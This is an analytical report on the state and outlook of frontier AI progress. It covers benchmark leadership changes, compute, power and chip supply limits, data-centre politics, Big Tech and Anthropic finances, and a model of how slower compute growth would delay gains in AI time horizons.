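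A company can hold the lead for longer than any one of its models does. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead "has changed hands 17 times" and describes much fiercer competition. But in the September edition of the index, OpenAI replaced its own model in 8 of the 17 changes up to June 2026. With successive models, the company held first place for more than six months from September 2024, for seven months from April 2025 and for six months from December 2025. Google's two leads in between each lasted about three weeks.

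Some leads may not have been real, because Epoch AI counts any higher score as a new leader, however small the difference. Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, which had led for a year, by 0.3 points, although each model's 90% interval was more than six points wide. The first new leader whose whole interval lay above GPT-4's was o1-mini in September 2024, a year and a half after GPT-4 came out. Recalculating the scores can also change the leader retroactively. GPT-5.5 Pro led Claude Fable 5 by 0.3 points in the July edition but trailed it by 0.8 in the September edition.

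### Why release dates mislead in both directions

Frequent updates to one model can make progress look faster than it is. Google released three dated versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro between March and June 2025, which scored 144.6, 143.0 and 145.8, a total gain of 1.2 points. OpenAI's three versions of GPT-4o gained 0.6 points in six months. But ignoring all such updates would miss some large gains. Anthropic's October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept the old name but scored 4.3 points higher than the first version, a larger gain than most newly numbered models make.

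Companies may also time their launches around a rival's. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex came out on the same day in February 2026, as did Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.20 later that month. In July, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 came out on the same day as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models and one day after Grok 4.5.

Chance could explain part of this. If the 21 full-size launches had fallen on random weekdays in that period, about one pair of rivals would have shared a date, and a common preference for midweek launches would raise that number. The three actual pairs suggest deliberate timing but don't prove it. If companies do time launches this way, a model may come out a few days or weeks earlier or later than it otherwise would. That would distort short gaps and brief leads but barely affect a yearly count.

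Models kept inside a company have the opposite effect, because progress continues without appearing in public scores. At Epoch AI's trend of 14 points a year, each month of delay hides about 1.2 points. Suppose a company starts to keep every new model for three months longer than before. Its public scores stall for three months, then rise at the old rate but stay 3.5 points below where they would have been. If the company later drops the extra delay, its scores catch up in a single jump.

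In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities on its own. Partner organisations were already using the model before any public release, but it is not in Epoch AI's release list from September. Developers have also withheld models for safety reasons, which makes a period with few releases even harder to interpret.

METR's visit to Anthropic gave a rare look at internal models, which release data leave out. Globaia reports that METR fitted a trend to the scores of Anthropic's released and internal models on the company's own version of the ECI. The scores rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and have risen by about 29 points a year since. METR's figure of 1.9 is the ratio of these two rates, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

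When METR added other companies' models to the fit, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR thinks 1.4 is closer to the truth if Anthropic was behind the frontier in 2025, but too low if the other companies had tuned their earlier models more closely to these benchmarks. Public scores support the first possibility. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it was four points behind OpenAI's o3.

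## Can the supply of chips, power and data centres keep growing?

The world's supply of AI computing power is growing about 2.5-fold a year, while the compute used in the largest training runs has grown four- or fivefold a year. Developers have made up the difference by training for longer and using a rising share of the world's AI chips. On current trends, a single developer would reach the largest share it can take some time between 2027 and 2029, after which its training compute could grow only as fast as the world's supply.

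### Four possible limits

In 2024, Epoch AI examined whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. The largest run would then use about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP (arithmetic operations), some 10,000 times as many as GPT-4. That is about the same jump in scale as from GPT-2, which wrote rudimentary text in 2019, to GPT-4. Epoch AI looked at four possible bottlenecks and estimated the largest run each would allow by 2030:

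| Bottleneck | Estimated supply for one developer's training | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at a single campus | 1 to 5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several regions | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency (delays inside the computer) | | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

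An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, the leading AI chip at the time. A token is a word or part of a word.

The power estimate starts from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s. Each chip needs about 1,700 watts, including cooling and other equipment, so the run needed 27 megawatts (MW). A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would use 5,000 times as much compute. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient by 2030, lower-precision arithmetic to double that efficiency, and runs to last three times as long. Together, these changes cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to just under 6 gigawatts (GW).

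Few sites could supply that much power, but a developer could spread training over several because the work splits up fairly easily. Each site processes its part of a batch of data, then the sites exchange results before starting the next batch. Even around an 11,000 km loop of fibre, signal delay adds only about a tenth of a second per exchange. Epoch AI expected American data centres to grow from 40 GW to as much as 90 GW by 2030, with about 30 GW of that for AI. If the largest company held a third of the AI capacity and put 80% of its share into one training run, that run would have about 8 GW.

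Epoch AI expected chip production to grow by 30 to 100% a year. The hardest steps to expand were advanced packaging, which joins the processor to its memory, and the production of high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI's middle estimate still allowed a training run of 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP, more than four times what the trend required.

Data was the least certain of the four constraints. The indexed web held around 500 trillion tokens, over 30 times the largest known training set. Developers usually scale up a model and its data in proportion, so 30 times the data would suit a model 30 times as large, and training it would take 900 times the compute. That is about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP, less than half the target. Images and video could plausibly triple the data. Models could also write training data for their successors, but this would roughly double the compute needed for each new model.

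Latency sets a limit because each batch must wait for the one before it, and larger models take longer to process a batch. Adding chips doesn't remove that wait. Larger batches reduce the number of steps, but beyond a certain batch size the model learns little more per step. The latency limit lay well above the other three.

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible, with power likely to run short first and chips second. That conclusion relies on the middle of very wide ranges of estimates. At the low ends, power, chips and data would each have kept the largest run below 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, and a developer limited to one badly supplied campus would have fallen short by a factor of 20.

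### What changed in the 2025 forecast

Epoch AI's later report *AI in 2030*, commissioned by Google DeepMind, again found no clear obstacle to continued growth until 2030. It forecasts that the largest training run would use about 10²⁹ FLOP, half the earlier figure, but would need about 10 GW of power instead of 6.

Shorter training runs could account for most of that increase in power per operation. In 2024, Epoch AI assumed that runs would grow from about 72 days to seven months. A year later, reports suggested that they had settled at around two months. A very long run is risky because a competitor can start later with better chips and methods and still finish first. But doing the same computation in less than a third of the time takes more than three times as many chips running at once, and proportionally more power.

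Epoch AI also became less worried about data. It thought developers might exhaust publicly available text before 2027, but reinforcement learning had shown that a small amount of human data could support a lot of training. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, probably used only tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems to train its R1 model to reason. The model generated trillions of tokens in its attempts to solve them.

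Power was still a problem. Epoch AI thought that solar power with batteries or gas plants off the grid could supply the largest sites quickly, but said that training runs needing more than a few gigawatts might be impossible to organise by 2030.

### Why larger sites could slow growth

A developer can run into delays long before it reaches a hard limit. In a separate analysis with figures for mid-2025, Epoch AI estimated how the wait for new computing power lengthens as the investment grows:

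| What the developer needs | Investment in compute | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | half a year |
| A new data centre | about $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10 to 30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | about $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | about $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

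Investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold expansion all at once, because they don't know what it would earn. They would rather fund one stage, see how the resulting products sell, and then decide on the next. If each stage takes longer to build, they also wait longer for the evidence they need.

Epoch AI's best guess was that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the wait for it. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, its stock could reach $1 trillion around 2030, but Epoch AI put the date at around 2035 after accounting for the longer waits.

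Five years is a surprisingly long delay, because going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes fewer than two tenfold steps. A simple model reproduces it, though Epoch AI may have calculated it differently. In this model, each round of investment multiplies the stock by 2.2, originally takes a year, and cannot start until the previous one finishes. OpenAI would need a little over five rounds. Each round makes the next wait about a third of a year longer, so the extra waits are roughly 0.3, 0.7, 1.0, 1.4 and 1.7 years, or about five years in total. Elsewhere in the same article, Epoch AI uses eight months per tenfold step and calls four months plausible. Those figures would reduce the delay to about three and a half years and less than two years, respectively.

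A company can start building a new site before the last one is finished, so long construction times don't necessarily slow growth. If it starts a larger site every year and each takes three years to build, it still opens a larger site every year once the first is ready. Long construction times slow growth only while they keep getting longer, or when investors insist on seeing results from one site before funding the next.

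Some developers have also built much faster than the table suggests. xAI finished its first Colossus data centre, with over 100,000 H100s, in 122 days. Companies can open a large campus one building at a time. QTS Richmond in Virginia has 16 buildings and a capacity of 921 MW. Cleanview's *The Third-Largest Data Center in America* reports that about two-thirds of that capacity has opened since the start of 2025.

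### Have the largest sites slowed down?

So far, they have not. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, and the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Computing power has grown faster still, because newer chips do more work per watt. Epoch AI finds that the record has doubled every seven months since August 2024. These are some of the record-holders, with its June 2026 projections for later sites:

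| Date | Site | Main user or owner | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | xAI | 100,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle | Anthropic | 300,000 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | Anthropic | 690,000 |
| July 2026 | Colossus 2 | xAI | 1.1 million |
| October 2027 (projected) | Goodnight | Google DeepMind | 2.0 million |
| November 2027 (projected) | Cedar Rapids | QTS | 3.5 million |
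| January 2028 (projected) | Hyperion | Meta | 3.7 million |

Colossus 2 was still the largest AI data centre in November 2026. The next record is projected for 15 months after it took the lead, whereas no earlier record had lasted six months. A gap like this is what we would expect if the lead-time argument is right. By January 2028, however, Hyperion would be only three or four months behind the old trend. Hyperion is also evidence against long delays, since Epoch AI's lead-time analysis had put it in late 2029 or 2030.

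The projections could be too low or too high. Epoch AI's list covers an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute, and a developer that builds as quickly as xAI did in 2024 could fill the gap with a site that doesn't exist yet. But the table lists no working chips at Hyperion even for December 2026, so it would have to become the world's largest data centre in about a year.

### Are chips still keeping up?

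The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023, when developers rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it grew roughly sixfold. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant. Any slowdown may also reflect a gap between chip generations, because Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, had not yet contributed to the company's reported sales by the end of July 2026.

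Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026, to about 2 million H100-equivalents. One quarter is too short to establish a trend, but this was a large addition to a world total that Epoch AI had estimated at around 20 million in May.

That total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, faster than sales, according to Epoch AI. Much of this growth came from the 2023 surge, which quickly multiplied a small stock. If yearly additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock's growth will eventually slow to the same rate. It has nearly done so already, at 2.6-fold over the latest year. Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips from its totals, but expects this to make little difference.

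Growth of 2.5-fold a year is close to what Epoch AI expected in 2024. It assumed that chip production would grow by 30 to 100% a year and that each year's new chips would be 44% faster than the previous year's, which together give growth of 1.9-fold to 2.9-fold a year. So far, chip supply has not fallen short of that forecast.

Memory may still limit growth. In 2024, manufacturers had nearly sold out of high-bandwidth memory until 2026, and much of their extra output came from factories that had made ordinary memory. One analyst firm expected production to grow 45% a year until 2028. That would not be enough if computing power is to grow 2.5-fold each year. Even if chips get 44% faster each year, that growth requires about 74% more chips annually, and newer chips tend to carry more memory each. Manufacturers would have to expand faster or convert more ordinary memory production, which could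 leave too little memory for phones and computers.

### Can the grid and local politics keep up?

American developers have already passed Epoch AI's 2024 forecast of up to 90 GW of data centres by 2030, if buildings under construction are counted. Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* (2026), which draws on thousands of satellite images, counts 65 GW in operation and another 58 GW under construction. The forecast now looks too cautious, although Epoch AI may define capacity a little differently and many of these buildings are for ordinary cloud services.

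The slowdown in Cleanview's title came in the third quarter of 2026, when developers began work on 8.4 GW, 28% less than in the record second quarter but 55% more than a year before. They started another 4.6 GW in October alone, so the slowdown may have been brief.

Connecting new data centres and power plants to the grid is harder than building them. According to Epoch AI's 2024 analysis, a new transmission line typically took about ten years, a new power plant waited five years for a grid connection, and a transformer could take two years to arrive. A gas plant could be ready in under two years, so many developers put gas generators next to the data centre to avoid waiting for a grid connection.

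According to Cleanview's *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant*, the state has permitted 620 gas engines for a single OpenAI campus. The first permit allowed 210, which would have supplied less than half of the power the campus needed. Texan data centres now have permits for about 26 GW of their own gas power, more than four times what the 2024 analysis expected a record training run to need. However, permitted plants still have to be built, and developers have to obtain the engines and turbines.

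Public opposition to data centres is growing. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* (2026) cites a March 2026 Gallup poll in which 71% of American adults opposed AI data centres in their local area. It also cites Pew surveys in which the share of respondents who thought data centres were mostly bad for the environment rose from 39% in January to 54% in the summer.

Some of this opposition now comes from elected officials. Nine states have a governor or governor-elect who has imposed or promised a pause on data centres, and Cleanview estimates that these states hold 41% of the country's planned capacity. In Arizona, SpaceX wants up to 6 GW for a campus that Elon Musk has named Colossus 3. Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 3 Named for 6 GW Cochise County Data Center* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general has asked Cochise County to delay its vote on the project.

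Most of the promised pauses would affect projects that have not started construction. Since large sites take up to two years to build, even strict pauses would have little effect on the computing power available in 2027. The effect could be large from about 2028, when the sites proposed today should open.

In the short run, the threat of a pause may speed up construction. Texas's governor-elect has promised to stop issuing permits, but she does not take office until 19 January 2027 and says she cannot stop projects that already have them. Cleanview expects the state to approve another 4 to 8 GW of gas power before then. Developers could also move to more permissive states or abroad, though 41% of planned capacity is a large share to move.

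### How large a share can one training run take?

Suppose the largest training run uses 2% of the world's AI chips while it is running. Its compute grows fivefold a year, and the world's supply grows 2.5-fold. The run's share then doubles every year:

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of supply | 2% | 4% | 8% | 16% | 32% | 64% | 128% |

If a frontier run used 2% of the world's AI chips and that share doubled every year, such a run would need all of them after log₂(100 / 2) ≈ 5.6 years. The 2% is close to Epoch AI's 2025 estimate that a frontier run used about 2.5% of installed capacity.

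No developer could get near 100% of the supply, because others want chips too. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used an estimated 10 to 15% of the world's AI compute for all its work, including research and serving customers. Putting 80% of that into one run would have used 8 to 12% of the supply. The more generous assumption in the 2024 analysis, that the leading company holds a third of all capacity, gives a share of about 26%.

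The next table shows how long a run would take to reach 10%, 25% and 100% under different assumptions:

| Assumption | Years to 10% | Years to 25% | Years to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 2.3 | 3.6 | 5.6 |
| Training compute grows 4-fold a year | 3.4 | 5.4 | 8.3 |
| Supply grows 3.3-fold a year | 3.9 | 6.1 | 9.4 |
| Runs become three times as long, once | 3.9 | 5.2 | 7.2 |

If the largest training run's share was 2.5% in the autumn of 2025, it would reach 10% in late 2027 and 25% around the end of 2028. In its mid-2025 analysis of lead times, Epoch AI estimated that developers had even less time, and could sustain fivefold growth for only another one or two years by shifting more of their compute to training.

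The way compute is divided among sites could limit training runs before the total supply does. Colossus 2 holds roughly 5% of the world's AI compute, so no run much larger than that could fit into one site today. Developers would have to spread larger runs over several sites. Epoch AI considers this feasible, but nobody has publicly shown it at this scale.

Developers can train a model with fewer chips by running them for longer. If training runs grew from two months to six, the largest would need a third as many chips, which would delay any chip shortage by about 1.6 years. But developers can't keep lengthening runs, because runs would soon last more than a year and the models would be out of date by the time training finished.

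Chip supply, measured in H100-equivalents, grows 2.5-fold a year, partly because chips keep improving. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300 delivers about 200 times the performance of its 2016 predecessor, the P100, for about 5.5 times the price. Since the growth in supply already includes such gains, better chips would push the limit back only if they improved faster than before.

More reinforcement learning would make it easier to spread training across many data centres, because they can run the model's practice attempts separately and exchange data less often. This makes power at any single site less of a problem. It doesn't reduce the total number of chips required, and long tasks add a new delay, since each attempt at a five-hour task may take hours to produce a result.

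Reinforcement learning also uses inference compute, which paying customers need. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that demand for inference compute appeared to be growing much faster than supply. Better software and hardware for running models have eased the pressure somewhat. Over the latest year, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. But if customers use up the gain, developers may find it harder to give training a larger share of their compute.

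The least certain number in the example is the growth of training compute. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) puts it at 4.1-fold a year since 2010, and *AI in 2030* at four- to fivefold, but both rely on models from 2025 or earlier. No public estimate appears to exist yet for the training compute of any closed frontier model released in 2026. In September, Epoch AI began to publish estimates for five leading developers (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026), but these combine the compute used for research, training and inference. A company's total could double while its largest training run stayed the same size, if all the extra chips were used to serve customers. The growth of training runs may therefore already have slowed towards the growth of supply, but outsiders can't measure whether it has.

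## Can developers keep paying, and how much would progress slow if they could not?

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta own many of the data centres that AI developers use, and they are increasing their investment by more than 70% this year. They can't keep up that growth rate until 2030. How much a slowdown in spending would slow progress depends on whether researchers need ever more computing power to find better methods. If they do, halving the growth of computing power would eventually halve the rate of progress.

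### Why spending can't keep growing at this rate

The Financial Times put the four companies' capital expenditure (capex), or spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and chips, at about $410 billion in 2025. After their first-quarter results in 2026, they planned to spend about $725 billion that year, 77% more. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) tracks how these plans changed, from over $640 billion in January to $720–745 billion in July and $720–740 billion in October. The small cut in October came from Microsoft, whose suppliers delivered capacity late, so it doesn't suggest a shortage of money.

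If spending grew 77% a year from $725 billion in 2026, it would reach $1.3 trillion in 2027, $2.3 trillion in 2028, $4.0 trillion in 2029 and $7.1 trillion in 2030. The US economy produces roughly $30 trillion a year. Even if it grows 5% a year in nominal terms, the four companies' investment, some of it abroad, would equal nearly a fifth of US output by 2030.

Forecasts for 2027 already fall below this curve. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) cites a Bank of America estimate that the largest cloud companies could invest up to $1.16 trillion in 2027, which would leave them about $163 billion short of cash. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ* reports that SpaceX, the owner of xAI, plans a much steeper rise in investment, from $88 billion in 2026 to $278 billion in 2027.

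### From profits to outside money

Together, the four companies can no longer pay for all of this out of their profits. In the third quarter of 2025, Google, Meta and Amazon had a combined $36.4 billion of free cash flow, the money a business has left after its running costs and capex. A year later they were $45.2 billion short, according to Financial Times figures cited by Finance.ua. Amazon accounted for about three-quarters of the shortfall. Microsoft still had $18.6 billion left over.

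Investors have to make up the difference. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that Google's parent company, Alphabet, plans to raise $85 billion by selling shares, and that Meta is looking for $95 billion. LaC News24 reports that five large technology companies also issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026.

The older businesses that used to fund the investment are growing more slowly. The Business Times' *Big Tech's US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026) reports that Alphabet's sales of search and related advertising grew at their slowest rate in five quarters, and sales at Amazon's online stores grew by only 2%. Google's own AI summaries partly caused its slowdown, because people who read them seldom click on the links below.

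Cloud computing is doing much better. In the third quarter, Google's cloud sales rose 103%, Microsoft's 48% and Amazon's 39%. Their combined cloud sales were about $110 billion, some $39 billion more than a year earlier. Over the same period, the four companies' quarterly capital spending rose by $94 billion. The increases aren't directly comparable, since a data centre bought this quarter should earn money for years. But the companies are clearly investing for future demand, and some of the current demand comes from AI developers who pay with investors' money.

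### What Anthropic's accounts show

Anthropic's accounts give the best public evidence on whether a frontier developer can cover its own costs. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October to prepare for its stock market listing, covered the first half of the year. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) describes an amended version that adds third-quarter results. The 2026 figures are unaudited, but they record actual sales and costs, whereas the "run rates" in most press reports extrapolate from a short recent period to a whole year.

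| 2026, in billions of dollars | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Compute and infrastructure | 3.4 | 5.6 | 9.9 |
| Revenue per dollar of compute | 1.40 | 2.08 | 1.72 |
| Operating result | −1.7 | +1.0 | −0.6 |

Some of these figures follow from others by subtraction, or from ratios that the investment-research firm Sacra gives.

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was twelve times as high as a year earlier, but quarterly growth slowed from more than 100% to 47%. The company blames its operating loss mainly on $5 billion of compute rented at short notice and a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching donations. Without the donation charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026), the company normally books compute 12 to 18 months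 ahead, but had to rent more because customers wanted more than it had.

The net loss is much larger, at $104 billion for the first nine months, but it is a poor measure of whether Anthropic can pay its bills. Some investors hold notes that they can exchange for shares. As Anthropic's valuation rises, the notes become more valuable, and accounting rules require Anthropic to record that increase as a loss. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* puts the loss from the notes at $94 billion.

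Selling access to Claude paid for Anthropic's research compute in the first half of 2026, but not quite for all its salaries and other costs as well. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at least 66% of the compute bill, or $5.9 billion, went to training, research and internal use. After the costs of serving customers, partner fees and marketing, Anthropic had nearly $11 billion left, about two-thirds of its revenue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the company profitable and notes that it had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion.

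Future bills are much larger. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), Anthropic has signed $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for computing. About $71 billion is due in the 12 months after September 2026, and a total of $452 billion by the end of 2030. Payments after the first year and through 2030 average about $117 billion a year, while Anthropic's revenue at the third quarter's pace would be $68 billion a year.

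Suppose Anthropic's revenue stopped growing today, its other cash costs stayed at about $23 billion a year, and it bought no compute beyond these commitments. It would fall short by roughly $26 billion in the first year and $72 billion a year after that. Anthropic had about $132 billion in September, and The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that its listing and a private share sale raised another $107 billion. If the company received all of that $107 billion, its money would last about four years.

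This calculation leaves out tax, fees and some large deals with no fixed amount, but it suggests that Anthropic would not quickly go bankrupt if its revenue stopped growing. A fall in revenue would be more dangerous. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, stresses that customers can leave at any time, while Anthropic must keep paying its suppliers. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) cites a Reuters report on an earlier, smaller total of $518 billion in commitments, about 80% of which Anthropic could not cancel or would owe whether or not it used the computers.

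OpenAI has filed confidentially for a stock market listing, so outsiders cannot check its cash burn this way. The best-known account of its plans is a September 2025 article in The Information, whose headline referred to a "$350 billion computing cost problem".

### Is it a bubble?

People who think revenue will justify the spending can point to how quickly Anthropic's revenue has overtaken its compute costs. In early 2025, the company earned 40 cents for every dollar it spent on compute. By the second quarter of 2026 it earned $2.08, and it still could not meet demand. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year before. If compute is scarce and each new batch sells out, ordering more makes sense.

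But scarcity also makes the accounts look better, because a company that is short of compute can keep every machine in use. Tom's Hardware notes that limited supply probably kept serving costs down. Once the large orders arrive, Anthropic may have more machines than it can keep in use. The analyst Jay Goldberg expects the company to return to profit for a quarter or two and then slip back into losses, Hindustan Times reports.

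Anthropic would also have to grow much more to justify its share price. Before the listing, the investment-data firm PitchBook (2026) estimated that a valuation of $965 billion required $345 billion to $450 billion of revenue in 2030. To reach that from the third quarter's pace, Anthropic would have to increase its revenue by about 50 to 60% a year for four years. PitchBook assumed lower margins than the prospectus seems to show, so somewhat less revenue might be enough. But investors in the November listing valued the company at about $1.5 trillion.

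Some of the money also comes from developers' suppliers and returns to them as sales. Google and Amazon invest in Anthropic, sell it computing power and resell its models. The buyers in Anthropic's $26 billion private share sale were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, which make chips or rent them out. A supplier that finances its own customer can report growing sales for a while even if the customer's business is weak. This concern seems limited for Anthropic so far, because it has plenty of revenue from other companies and has spent very little of the money it raised.

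Investors became less willing to pay in the autumn. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta lost about $900 billion of market value on 29 October, after their quarterly results. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* that the S&P 500 fell 4.4% in early November and that the Nasdaq entered a correction, which means it fell at least 10% from its peak.

Anthropic went ahead with its listing on 19 November and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares went on sale at $83 and closed the first day at $97.17, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. Six days later they traded as low as $73.85. CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026) reports that an index of chip companies had by then lost more than 43% since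 its June record.

Share prices are a poor test of whether AI earns enough to justify its cost. They also fell because voters had backed limits on data centres, the US government had proposed new tariffs and inflation had risen. Dell's shares dropped 5.7% even though it had raised its forecasts for revenue and profit. But falling prices matter to companies that need to raise money, and they affect the weakest borrowers first. The yield on bonds of CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, rose to almost 18%. To repay $1 billion in equal instalments over five years, a company needs about $237 million a year at 6% interest and $320 million at 18%, so chips bought with the more expensive loan have to earn about a third more every year.

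Anthropic's revenue could keep growing fast and its investors could still lose money if they paid for even faster growth. The pace of development, however, depends on whether investors keep supplying larger sums each year. Existing contracts and cash will probably cover spending in 2027. After that, spending seems very likely to grow more slowly than 77% a year, even if the revenue is real.

### How less compute would slow progress

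Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a simple model of what would happen next. In it, an AI model's time horizon Y depends on effective compute, which is training compute C times an algorithmic multiplier A:

Y = F(AC)

A second equation describes how researchers improve A. They run experiments, which take research compute E:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

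The exponent λ measures how much more progress researchers get from more experiments, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as methods improve. Both are positive. Dividing by A gives the growth rate of algorithms, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β.

In steady growth, that rate stays constant, so A^β has to grow exactly as fast as E^λ. If g stands for the growth rate of each quantity, then β × g(A) = λ × g(E), and therefore:

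g(A) = (λ/β) × g(E)

The steady rate of algorithmic progress is stable. If algorithms improved faster than this rate, the easy ideas would run out faster than new compute could compensate, and progress would slow back down to it. If they improved more slowly, growing compute would speed progress up again.

If training and research compute both grow at rate g, effective compute grows at (1 + λ/β) × g. Whitfill and colleagues also argue that F is a power law, so each doubling of effective compute multiplies the time horizon by the same factor. The horizon's growth rate is then proportional to g, so it halves if g halves.

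Halving growth here means halving the exponent. If compute grows fourfold a year, which is two doublings, half that growth is one doubling a year. The table uses two values from the paper, 0.95 for λ/β and 0.454 for the power that links effective compute to time horizon.

| | Compute grows fourfold a year | Compute doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly gain from better algorithms | 3.7-fold | 1.9-fold |
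| Growth in effective compute | 15-fold | 3.9-fold |
| Growth in time horizon | 3.4-fold | 1.8-fold |
| Time for the horizon to double | 7 months | 14 months |

The first column comes out close to METR's long-run doubling time of seven months, which is reassuring.

This model's result depends heavily on the link between algorithms and compute. If algorithms kept improving 3.7-fold a year regardless of compute, the same slowdown would cut the growth of the horizon by only about a quarter.

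Slower compute growth would take time to have its full effect on progress. Researchers would still have all their existing chips, so algorithms would at first keep improving at nearly the old rate. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that this adjustment has a half-life of months while compute is growing as fast as it is now, and slightly longer after a slowdown. If compute stopped growing altogether, researchers would still find new ideas, but each would add proportionally less, so progress would gradually fade.

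### The evidence for the model and its forecasts

Whitfill and colleagues tested the power law on two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, because the different-sized models within each family differ in compute but share the same algorithms. They estimated most of the horizons from other benchmarks and measured those of the Llama models directly, though less carefully than METR usually does. On a logarithmic chart, the points lay close to straight lines with a common slope across about four orders of magnitude of compute. That shared slope explained 91% of the variation within each family and benchmark, or 95% after correcting for how efficiently each model had used its compute.

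The lines flatten somewhat at the top, and two families are not many. The paper itself doesn't treat the result as decisive.

The same data give an estimate of algorithmic progress. Horizons rose faster than training compute alone can explain, and if better algorithms account for the rest, they multiplied effective compute by about 3.5 each year. A 2024 estimate that used a different method was similar, though it left out improvements made after pretraining. But the 95% interval around 3.5 runs from about 2 to 37, so the agreement may be partly luck.

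Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's projections of its compute spending until 2030, which The Information had reported. They assumed that compute would keep getting cheaper at its past rate and that growth after 2030 would stay at its 2029–2030 level. Under these assumptions, OpenAI's compute stays near its past trend until about 2028, and then its growth slows.

| Milestone | Delay compared with the old trend |
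|---|---|
| One-week tasks at 50% success | 2 years |
| One-month tasks at 50% success | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks at 80% success | 7 years |

Later milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them has to happen during the slow period. If progress ran at half speed from 2028, a milestone due in 2029 would arrive in 2030, but one due in 2032 would arrive in 2036. If the flattening in the test data is real, the delays would be even longer, and models would reach 50% success on one-week tasks seven years late instead of two.

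These delays come from OpenAI's own plans and don't require a crash or a failed share sale. A company that raised less money than it hoped would slow down sooner.

Progress since then has been faster than the baseline. Claude Opus 4.6 reached a time horizon of 12 hours in February 2026. A working month, about 167 hours, is a little under four doublings away, so models would reach it in the spring of 2028 even at the old rate of one doubling every seven months. But horizons have doubled every three or four months since 2024, and no public data show a matching jump in the growth of compute. The model assumes steady growth in both, so it does not account for a discovery like reinforcement learning for reasoning. Another such discovery could mask the effect of a compute slowdown for a year or two.

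### Does research labour really not matter?

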